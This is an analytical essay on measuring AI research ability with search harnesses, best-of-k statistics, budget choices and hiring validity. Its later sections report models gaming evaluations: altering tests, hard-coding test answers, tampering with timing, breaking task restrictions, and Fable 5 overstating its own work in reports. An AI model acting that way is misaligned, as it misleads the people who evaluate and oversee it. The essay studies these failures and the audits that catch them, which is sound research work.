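*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs automatically. In each round, the system picks one program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. A language model suggests edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, scores the new program and adds it to the database if it is promising. To save computation, the system can try each program on easy tests first and run harder tests only on those that do well.

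Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and improved on it in about 20 percent. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on how people have used the system, reports that the system found better rules for which data to discard from fast memory in two days. Similar work had previously taken people months. The update doesn't give the number of programs the system tried in that time.

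Dmytro's experiment on the take-home ran such a search using Gemini 3 Pro and OpenEvolve, a public system. Ten of the first 15 programs failed. The fifth program took 12,865 cycles, the tenth took 2,637 and the twelfth took 2,160, about where the search stalled. The first 15 rounds cost $3 and all 45 cost $9. With the same settings, GPT-5.2 made the starting program only 3.84 times faster in 30 rounds, compared with 68.5 times for Gemini 3 Pro, so even a good harness depends heavily on its model.

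It is less clear how much the evolution itself contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared an evolutionary system called ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20 per problem. The first simple method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have changed some of these results, but much of the benefit seems to come from trying many times.

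### The mathematics of best-of-*k*

Running *k* attempts and keeping the best is called best-of-*k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
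| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A model that fails a problem nine times out of ten will usually solve it if it gets ten attempts and the harness can check whether an answer is correct.

For graded scores, the formula for the best of *n* people also applies to *k* attempts by one model. Suppose a model's scores average two standard deviations below a person's, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If each makes one attempt, the model wins about 8 percent of the time. But the best of 100 attempts by the model averages 2.5 standard deviations above the model's mean, or half a standard deviation above the person's. It beats the person's single attempt about 68 percent of the time, even though the person is much better at the task.

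A second attempt would put the person back ahead on average. The better of two independent human attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the person's mean, slightly higher than the model's best of 100. The number of attempts the model needs also rises steeply with the size of the gap. It needs about 27 attempts to make up two standard deviations on average, about 440 to make up three and nearly 20,000 to make up four.

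All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model often fail on the same tasks. A model that solves 10 percent of tasks might have a 10 percent chance on every task, or it might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest. Ten attempts would raise its success rate to 65 percent in the first case and leave it at 10 percent in the second. METR's results for GPT-5 were a mixture of the two cases, with some two-hour tasks that it always passed and others that it always failed.

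The same applies to graded scores. If all of a model's attempts at a task share a fraction *r* of the variance, the expected advantage of the best of *k* attempts is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). When half the variance is shared, the best of 100 is expected to be only 1.8 standard deviations above the model's mean, and the model in the example would need about 260 attempts to match the person.

*Does AI speed up research?* compares agents to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can only reach the low branches. It estimates that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. A second run finds mostly the same improvements as the first, so running an agent twice would not produce two weeks' worth.

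### What search added on the take-home

Hume lists several scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the take-home, and comparing them partly separates the effect of the harness from the effect of time.

| How Opus 4.5 worked | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude Code session, with a hint | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Improved harness | "Many hours" | 1,363 |

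With the time held at two hours, the harness saved 211 cycles. Running it for another nine and a half hours saved only 92 more, a reduction of about 2.4 percent each time the running time doubled.

Anthropic then improved the harness in a way not specific to this problem, and the count fell by another 124 cycles. If the earlier rate had continued, the old harness would have needed about 145 hours to reach the same count. That estimate is weak because it rests on two measurements, and Hume doesn't say how long the improved harness ran, so extra time may account for part of the gain. Still, the model was the same throughout, and its score improved by 24 percent between the ordinary session and the best search.

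More search can also partly make up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 1,548 cycles after much more than two hours in the harness, which beat Opus 4.5's two-hour harness score. But Opus 4.5 did far better in one ordinary session than Claude Opus 4 did in many hours of search.

In the two-hour harness test, the model had the same elapsed time as applicants, but probably more working time. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts ran in parallel. If there were 20, the model worked for 40 hours in total, compared with an applicant's two.

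But the human record was also the best of many attempts, perhaps 330, so it is reasonable to compare it with the best of many model runs. That comparison doesn't show who would win if the record holder and the model each had one attempt, or if the record holder had a week.

### Equal budgets with different winners

A fair comparison gives both sides the same budget, but budgets can be measured in several ways. Suppose a person works on a task for eight hours, uses four hours of accelerator time to run experiments, and scores 70 points, at a total cost of $800. Each attempt by a model takes an hour, costs $20 and uses one hour of accelerator time. The model's scores are independent across attempts, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and its owner can run 20 attempts at once.

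| What both sides get the same amount of | Attempts by the model | Its expected best score | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (4 hours on an accelerator) | 4 | 60 | Person |
| Total working time (8 hours) | 8 | 64 | Person |
| Money ($800) | 40 | 72 | Model |
| Elapsed time (8 hours) | 160 | 77 | Model |

The right budget depends on which resource is scarce. Elapsed time matters most when a deadline is close. Computation matters more to a laboratory with a fixed number of accelerators and a long queue of experiments. Money is a good general measure because it covers both salaries and hardware, but it changes with prices. Total working time is the least useful measure for a company's decisions, because an hour of a model's time costs far less than an hour of an engineer's, but it does show how much of a model's lead comes from working longer.

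Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the same computing budget on eight AI research tasks, with 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU to use within 120 hours of elapsed time. People and models designed the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for both. At least two experts attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task but averaged six runs of each model, so only the human scores benefited from picking the best attempt.

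Claude Opus 5.5 was still 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half the computation to reach the same score. Giving both the same budget would favour the model even more, because its runs cost an average of $282 and human attempts $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. For the price of one human attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

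The computation budget in this test doesn't count the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. The total cost rose by 53 percent. That trade might be acceptable to someone limited by accelerators rather than money.

Even comparisons between two kinds of machine search depend on the budget. Researchers usually give evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program used about six times as many tokens as an independent one. With equal tokens, and with programs that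 exploited the scoring removed, evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In one of those 12, it went from 2 percent ahead to 1 percent behind, a difference too small to be sure of. In the other three combinations, all on the same geometry problem, it kept a lead of 23 to 28 percent. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget they compared, while independent sampling had nearly stopped, so a bigger budget might have increased evolution's lead.

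The number of runs also affects which method scores highest. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about moving data cheaply between computers, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three when each method was run once, but the highest when each was run 40 times and only its best result counted. A developer who reports results for only one number of runs can therefore make either a good or a poor method look like the winner.

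### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between its researchers and a long machine search on a real research problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem is a proxy for a future one, in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

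The weak teacher was a small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was the larger Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent after training on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

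Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, and after five days they had a method that recovered 97 percent. Each copy had its own workspace and the code for the human baselines, and could submit answers to a remote server for scoring. The copies posted findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code.

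| Budget | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Total working time | About 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days | 800 hours |
| Money | About $13,300 in pay at TasteVal's rate, plus computing | About $18,000, including computing |

The agents worked about seven times as long as the researchers but probably cost a similar amount. The difference in results was so large that giving both groups exactly the same budget would be unlikely to change which did better.

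But the researchers tuned four existing methods to provide a baseline, while the agents could try anything and started from what the researchers had found. Nobody tested what two researchers would achieve if they had 800 hours and could invent new methods. The result is good evidence that the search found much better methods than a week of tuning did, but weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers than the people.

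People also guided the search more than the headline result suggests. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas, so the nine of them amounted to far fewer than nine independent attempts, and they made much less progress. Even so, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents without them recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human baseline, or somewhat less than 69 percent. More detailed guidance didn't help. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick check that used little compute before committing to a full experiment.

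The agents could also request unlimited scores, which came from the test data. Choosing the best of many methods on the same data tends to reward luck as well as quality, so 97 percent probably overstates how well the method works on other data. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding data not used to develop them. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding results worse. These results suggest that the best method was much more than a lucky fit to the chat data, though its advantage varied a lot between tasks.

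The agents' work transferred poorly to a production-scale model. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that the signal they had drawn from the model was too weak, since they had asked it only for a one-word choice between two answers.

Anthropic's announcement says that this trial used the agents' "most effective method", but according to the full study, the method used had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the original task, while the best method had recovered 97 percent. The trial suggests that a method found on small models may fail on large ones, but it doesn't show whether the best method would have failed too.

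### Whether bought search counts as ability

The best argument for counting search toward an AI's score is that a laboratory can buy it. A company that wants a faster program can run a model in a harness overnight, and the score with the harness predicts the company's result better than the score from one session does. Google has offered AlphaEvolve for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Its users don't care how many slower programs the search discarded. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which could repay the cost of the search many times over.

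Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and judging which results to trust. A researcher with poor taste wastes months on bad ideas, but bad ideas matter less if each costs a few dollars to test. The weak-to-strong study supports this for problems with a clear score, and its agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

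This argument is much weaker when scoring is slow or expensive. In Dmytro's experiment, a round took about three minutes, including the time the model took to write the program. If testing an idea meant training a model for a week, 100 attempts in series would take almost two years, and 100 in parallel would need 100 times the hardware. In such work, choosing the right idea first saves far more time or hardware than writing the code quickly. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need manual experiments, because it relies on automatic scoring. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it was unusually well suited to automation.

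The score also has to be reliable. If random noise in the scoring varies as much as the true quality of the attempts, the highest-scoring of 100 attempts will be only about 1.8 standard deviations better than average in true quality, instead of the 2.5 expected without noise. Its measured score, however, will be about 3.5 of those standard deviations above average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they used search to design ways of combining several model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The search methods picked designs that had scored well in three evaluations. On new problems, the designs' accuracy fell sharply, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

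Models can still search when the score is hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function and the data for checking progress on four of their tasks, and in almost every run the models built their own test data and continued searching with that. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, but four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so models might compare better with experts who lacked it too.

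A search's results also depend on how someone sets up the problem. In one mathematical problem that Gideoni and colleagues studied, the aim was to make a number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested lowered the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider range of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation, which people came up with, lowered the number further by nearly 20 times as much as the original search had.

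## When a higher score is not better work

If there is a way to score higher without doing the task any better, a long search will probably find it, because the harness keeps whichever program scores highest. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system raises the measured score in a way that doesn't achieve what the task's designer wanted.

Suppose one attempt in 200 happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring. A person who tries ten changes during a two-hour test then has about a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, while a harness that makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 99 percent chance. The harness will also tend to keep the exploit, because skipping work usually saves more time than doing it well.

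People who notice a flaw in a test have reasons not to exploit it. A job applicant, for example, knows what the employer is looking for and gains little from a trick they may have to explain at the interview.

In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had to speed up a server that runs a language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex submitted a server that appeared to produce 118 million tokens per second because the run had interfered with the measurement. The server also had to answer at least 122 of 500 questions correctly, to show that it hadn't lost much accuracy, and it got exactly 122. A speed that high is easy to dismiss, but it's much harder to tell whether a 20 percent gain is real.

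### A speed record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Programmers compete to train a neural network on it to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on a single Nvidia A100 chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) introduced a program that does this in 3.29 seconds, and a later version takes 2.59 seconds. The company Hiverge then cut the time to 1.98 seconds.

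In July 2026 Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, tested whether models could beat this record. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five runs, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum gave them Jordan's slower one instead.

| Model | Starting program | Reduction in time, as measured during the runs |
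|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Hiverge's | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jordan's | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Jordan's | 23.4% |

Most of the gain for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from training for less time. Fulcrum had lengthened Jordan's schedule to 10.5 passes through the images so that the starting program would reliably reach 94 percent, and every run cut this to between 9 and 9.75 passes. Part of the gain therefore probably came from removing extra training that Fulcrum had added.

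Fable 5 made a real advance. Fulcrum removed the changes it considered gaming from Fable 5's best run and ran the resulting program 200 times. It averaged 1.828 seconds, 7.6 percent less than Hiverge's time. The main new idea was to begin training on shrunken images, 24 pixels wide instead of 32, and move up to full size later. Small images contain less information, so the training needs a few more steps, but the early steps are much faster. The technique is common in contests with larger images, but none of the public CIFAR-10 record programs had used it. Four of Fable 5's five runs used some form of it. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea in its first run, wrongly stated that Jordan's fastest programs already did something like it, and never tried it.

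The rest of Fable 5's gain came from changing what the clock measured. The model moved preparatory work to before the timed part, resubmitted programs hoping to get a faster machine, and let the chip cool down before each timed run. With the first two tricks, its best program would have had a time of 1.726 seconds, a reduction of 12.7 percent. About 60 percent of that reduction was real. The audited gain is also about a third of the 22 percent in the table, but this comparison is rough because the table's figure came from different timing software and far fewer repeats.

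Much of the gaming began after the harness prompted the model to continue. In one run, Fable 5 reported that its work was complete after using half of its tokens. The harness prompted it to keep improving its solution until the budget ran out, and the model then came up with the cooling trick. In two other runs, a roughly 60-round search for fast machines and a switch to two chips each began right after a similar prompt. Prompting a model to continue can therefore lead to more gaming as well as more work, once the model has run out of better ideas.

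Fable 5 called its changes to the algorithm "genuine" but did not use that word for the cooling or the choice of machine. Fulcrum's impression was that the model knew the latter two were not real improvements but did not regard them as cheating. The model's account of its own work was also unreliable. In one final report, it listed several features of Hiverge's program as its own work and described progress from a 12-second starting point, although that run had started at about 2.17 seconds.

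Fulcrum called the starting point the human record, but Hiverge may well have used its own AI agent to set it. Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*, a talk by one of Hiverge's founders, presents the company's product as an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, though it doesn't mention CIFAR-10. Jordan's 2.59 seconds is a safer human baseline. Fable 5's audited program takes 29 percent less time, but most of that lead comes from Hiverge's work.

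### Altered tests and broken instructions

On the first day after Anthropic released its take-home, it received solutions that ran in under 1,300 cycles, better than any score it had listed for a model. Anthropic found that all of them were invalid because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

Anthropic describes how this can happen without obvious intention to cheat. A model notices that the simulator supports several cores and splits the work between them, but sees no speedup because Anthropic deliberately disabled the extra cores. It then finds the setting that limits the chip to one core, mistakes the limit for a bug and removes it.

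No one could have identified these solutions from their cycle counts alone, since sambhavg later reached 1,218 cycles. Anthropic now asks entrants to confirm that the test files are unchanged and to report the count from the original tests, which takes two commands. Paradigm's leaderboard depends less on trusting entrants. Paradigm runs an entrant's code only to produce the list of chip instructions, then checks and simulates those instructions with its own software.

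Anthropic had a related problem with its kernel task. Earlier system cards included two more variants, "multicore" and "vec", which used the same kernel but restricted the optimisations a model could make. The harness repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to break the restrictions. The grader did not reject the resulting programs. Anthropic concluded that the scores reflected "a combination of true performance and willingness to violate instructions" and stopped using both variants. It kept the unrestricted version.

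Of two equally skilled models, the one that followed instructions more carefully could have scored much lower on the retired variants and appeared to be the worse engineer.

### Programs that work only on the tests

A program can also score too high because the tests cover too little. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 250 problems in which models write kernels to replace those in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. One problem asked for a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test data contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that recognised the test and returned the data unchanged. The program passed every test and ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

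Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, which affected 11.6 percent of the problems. They also timed PyTorch with a fast hardware mode switched on, which the benchmark had left off although users can enable it with one line of code. With both corrections, the kernels from GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch. On problems that combine several operations, almost all of the drop came from the faster PyTorch baseline. This suggests checking that the baseline is running at full speed before looking for cheating.

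Search can select a fake solution over a real one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests visible and others hidden. On one task, the agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the visible tests and their correct answers. The search selected the table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

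Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and in several settings they widened it. Deliberate tricks like the table were rare. More often, an agent built features that each passed their own test but failed when a task combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

The newest models have the same weakness. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts each at 26 engineering tasks that take hours. On average, the models scored 18 points lower (out of 100) on hidden cases than on the cases they could test against. They also overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, so asking a model to predict its hidden score is little help.

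Cole and colleagues audited every attempt and gave zero to any in which a model's deliberate cheating had reached the submitted work. This changed only eight of 2,912 scores and none of the rankings. The tasks had already been tested against agents told to raise the score without doing the work, which may be why so little cheating got past the grader. In a test this well defended, solutions that fail outside the examples are a bigger concern than cheating.

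This also reduces the benefit of best-of-*k*. For the seven strongest models, choosing the best of eight attempts by its hidden score added 14 to 18 points to the average. Choosing by the scores the agent could see added only about half as much. In real engineering nobody has the hidden scores in advance, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

### Memorised solutions

A model can also score well by reproducing someone else's solution from memory. Fulcrum found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised the whole of Jordan's CIFAR-10 program and that Fable 5 had memorised the whole of Hiverge's. If Fable 5 had started from Jordan's program and written out Hiverge's from memory, it would have cut the time by 24 percent, three times its real gain over Hiverge, without any new ideas.

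Turning off internet access doesn't stop a model from reciting a solution it has memorized. Fulcrum dealt with this by starting from the latest record, so reciting that record would gain nothing. This worked for Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to start from an older program, so remembering parts of Hiverge's program could have helped them.

Memory can also distort comparisons between models. Some weaker models remembered ideas from Jordan's program but could not reproduce all of it. On a test that started from an ordinary, slow program, they would have scored lower than Opus 4.8 partly because they remembered less.

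Recalling the right solution is also useful at work, but as with Hume's transposition problem, it shows little about how a model would do on problems nobody has solved yet.

### Reviewing 2,000 entries

OpenAI learned how much work it takes to check AI-assisted entries when it ran its Parameter Golf contest in 2026. Participants had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model and its training code together could take up no more than 16 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, over 1,000 people submitted more than 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and the vast majority said they had used coding agents.

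When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other participants' agents sometimes copied its idea and developed it further. A contest with a public leaderboard works a little like a shared evolutionary search, so one undetected flaw can misdirect many agents at once.

At times OpenAI received hundreds of entries a day, too many for people to inspect. It built a bot from its coding agent Codex to flag suspicious entries for human review. OpenAI also judged and independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard, and confirmed that each had set a record when submitted.

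The computing for such checks is affordable. Retraining all 2,000 entries once would take about 2,700 chip-hours, and the contest's sponsor had donated a million dollars' worth of computing. Finding people to read the entries is harder. At half an hour each, all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

Some entries also needed judgement. In one, the model kept learning during the final evaluation from text it had already predicted. After careful review, OpenAI allowed this because the model's predictions were scored before it learned from the text.

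### What the checks cost

No single check catches everything, and some become far more expensive on longer tasks.

| Check | Example | Cost in that case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Zhang and colleagues' extra inputs | Little, since they reused the models' existing programs | Tampering with the clock |
| Fresh random inputs | Paradigm's nine inputs per entry | Nine simulations | Recalled solutions |
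| Repeated runs | Fulcrum's 200 repeats | About six minutes of training time | A trick that works every time |
| Human audit | Fulcrum's regrading of Fable 5 | Expert time | Anything the auditor doesn't understand |

Fulcrum could afford 200 repeats because each took less than two seconds. Testers on long tasks have to accept fewer repeats and more uncertainty.

A few repeated runs may not settle a close result. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a harder CIFAR-10 contest with a target of 96 percent accuracy. Agents cut the training time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. Each program had to average at least 96 percent over ten runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. One fast program failed with an average of 95.956 percent. The winner averaged 96.008 percent, which is less than one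 image per run above the target on a test of 10,000 images, so it might have failed in another ten runs.

Automated checks can handle larger numbers of submissions. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checked kernels as they ran and also used a language model to read their code. It rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5 percent of all submissions. The most common trick was to calculate at a lower precision than the task required.

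Good test design can prevent most of these problems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting more than a week, on a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In earlier runs, models had exploited the rules on repeated measurements. This time, every record claim needed eight training runs on fixed seeds that the model could not change, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. A language model also audited the runs every hour. After hundreds of audit reports showed no cheating, Prime Intellect stopped the hourly audits and checked the results itself.

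Fable 5 also took part in this contest and did best of the entrants, needing 2,726 steps. The starting program needed 3,290, and the human record was 2,600. The score counted steps instead of seconds, so a faster machine or a cooler chip would not have helped. Fable 5 gamed Fulcrum's clock but apparently didn't cheat here, so gaming depends on the test as well as on the model.

### How much of a win should wait

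Gaming inflates scores by different amounts, so no standard correction can account for it. With the gaming removed, about a third of Fable 5's measured gain remained, GPT-5.5's entire lead over PyTorch disappeared, and the OWE-Bench rankings did not change. A huge lead is no more trustworthy than a small one, as shown by the server that scored 118 million tokens per second.

Researchers should therefore not claim that a model beat the best human until someone other than the model has read the winning program and rerun it with untouched tests. Such claims usually rest on the model's highest-scoring attempt, which is also the most likely to contain a trick because the search selected it for its score. Auditing one program is feasible even when auditing the whole search is not. If the program fails the audit, the auditor can move on to the next best.

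Claims about a model's average score need less checking. If a tenth of the attempts involve gaming, a random sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one, and the testers then know to look further.

Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary session on the take-home comes close to this standard because Hume watched it. The record in Anthropic's launch announcement came from parallel attempts, which nobody can watch in the same way, so confidence in it depends on checking the winning program.

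## What a timed task leaves out of research

An audit of the winning program can confirm that a model did a task well. Employers infer more from an applicant's score, expecting someone who can speed up a program in two hours to be good at the rest of the job, although the test covers only a small part of it. Research on hiring shows how well this inference works for people and helps explain why it may fail for a model.

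### Why work samples work for people

A work sample is a hiring test in which applicants do part of the job, such as repairing faulty electric motors. Anthropic's take-home is an example. Psychologists judge such a test by its validity, the correlation between test scores and later job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. A validity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

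In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research and estimated the validity of work samples at 0.54, the highest of 19 selection methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and got lower estimates for most methods. They compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

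| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Level exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Structured interviews (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Tests of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

A statistical correction made many of the old figures too high. When employers hire by test score, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which makes the test look less predictive than it is. If an employer hires the top half of applicants, the standard deviation of their scores is 60 percent of that for all applicants. Researchers had scaled up the correlations to allow for this. But about 80 percent of the studies tested existing employees hired by some other method, which usually shrinks the spread of scores by less than a tenth. Schmidt and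 Hunter had been unable to make this correction for work samples, so the lower work-sample figure probably comes from newer data.

A validity of 0.33 is useful to an employer but still allows large errors in predicting performance. Suppose scores and job performance both follow bell curves. The best of 1,000 applicants scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. On average, that person would perform only about 1.1 standard deviations above the average applicant, and would have roughly a one in eight chance of being worse than average at the job. So even among people, a record test score is weaker evidence of record job performance than it seems.

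A work sample predicts job performance partly because people who have the skills it tests tend to have other useful skills too. Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of 0.38 between work samples and general mental ability, which also predicts performance. Someone who does well on the test therefore tends to learn quickly, and will probably pick up parts of the job that the test left out.

Employers also rely on abilities that nearly every applicant has. An engineer remembers what the team agreed last week, notices when a request makes no sense, and can work on one project for months. Validity studies reveal little about these abilities, because a trait that everyone shares can't explain why one person does better than another. Employers don't test for them because they don't need to with human applicants. But a model might lack one of these abilities and still get the top score.

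### When the same score means different things

A test designed for people can give a model a score without measuring what it measures in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead.

The property that a test needs before anyone can compare two groups is measurement invariance. It holds when members of different groups who have the same underlying ability also get the same distribution of scores:

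*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the test score, *ξ* is the true ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once you know someone's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score.

Psychologists often check this with a simple model of how ability produces a score:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

The constant *α* is the score at zero ability, *λ* is how much the score rises per unit of ability, and *ε* is noise. If *α* or *λ* differs between groups, the same score stands for different abilities. Suppose that, ignoring noise, people score 50 + 10*ξ* on a speed-up task, while a model trained on thousands of similar tasks scores 75 + 5*ξ* because practice has raised its score whatever its general engineering ability. A score of 80 then corresponds to an ability of 3 for a person but 1 for the model.

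Outsiders can't check this for the take-home. They would need scores from many applicants and many models on several related tests, and Anthropic has published only its best human score.

Matching human averages is no substitute for such a check. On a common personality test, people's average scores fall between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model can also score near the middle by giving the same answer to every question, because some questions are reverse-scored. Its profile would look human even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the questions.

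Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI. This goes too far when a task like the take-home is used only to claim that the model writes faster programs for this chip, because the cycle count measures that directly. Their argument is much stronger against the further claim that the model is a better engineer.

Psychologists also distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a vision system trained to recognise pedestrians. The system may do this well without being able to read the street signs around them, whereas a human driver can't separate recognising pedestrians from everything else they know about streets. People judging a machine can easily assume that it has the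 related knowledge too. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study to show how human bias can affect the interpretation of such comparisons.

Performance can also understate competence, as it did when Opus 4.5 first failed Hume's transposition problem.

### Whether models' skills go together

Models' benchmark scores are closely related, so a model that scores high on one test is likely to score high on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks in which a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model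 evaluations* (2026) describes another study in which the average correlation was 0.56.

A test score is some evidence of wider ability. A model that sets a record on a speed-up task is probably also better than older models at debugging, mathematics and much else.

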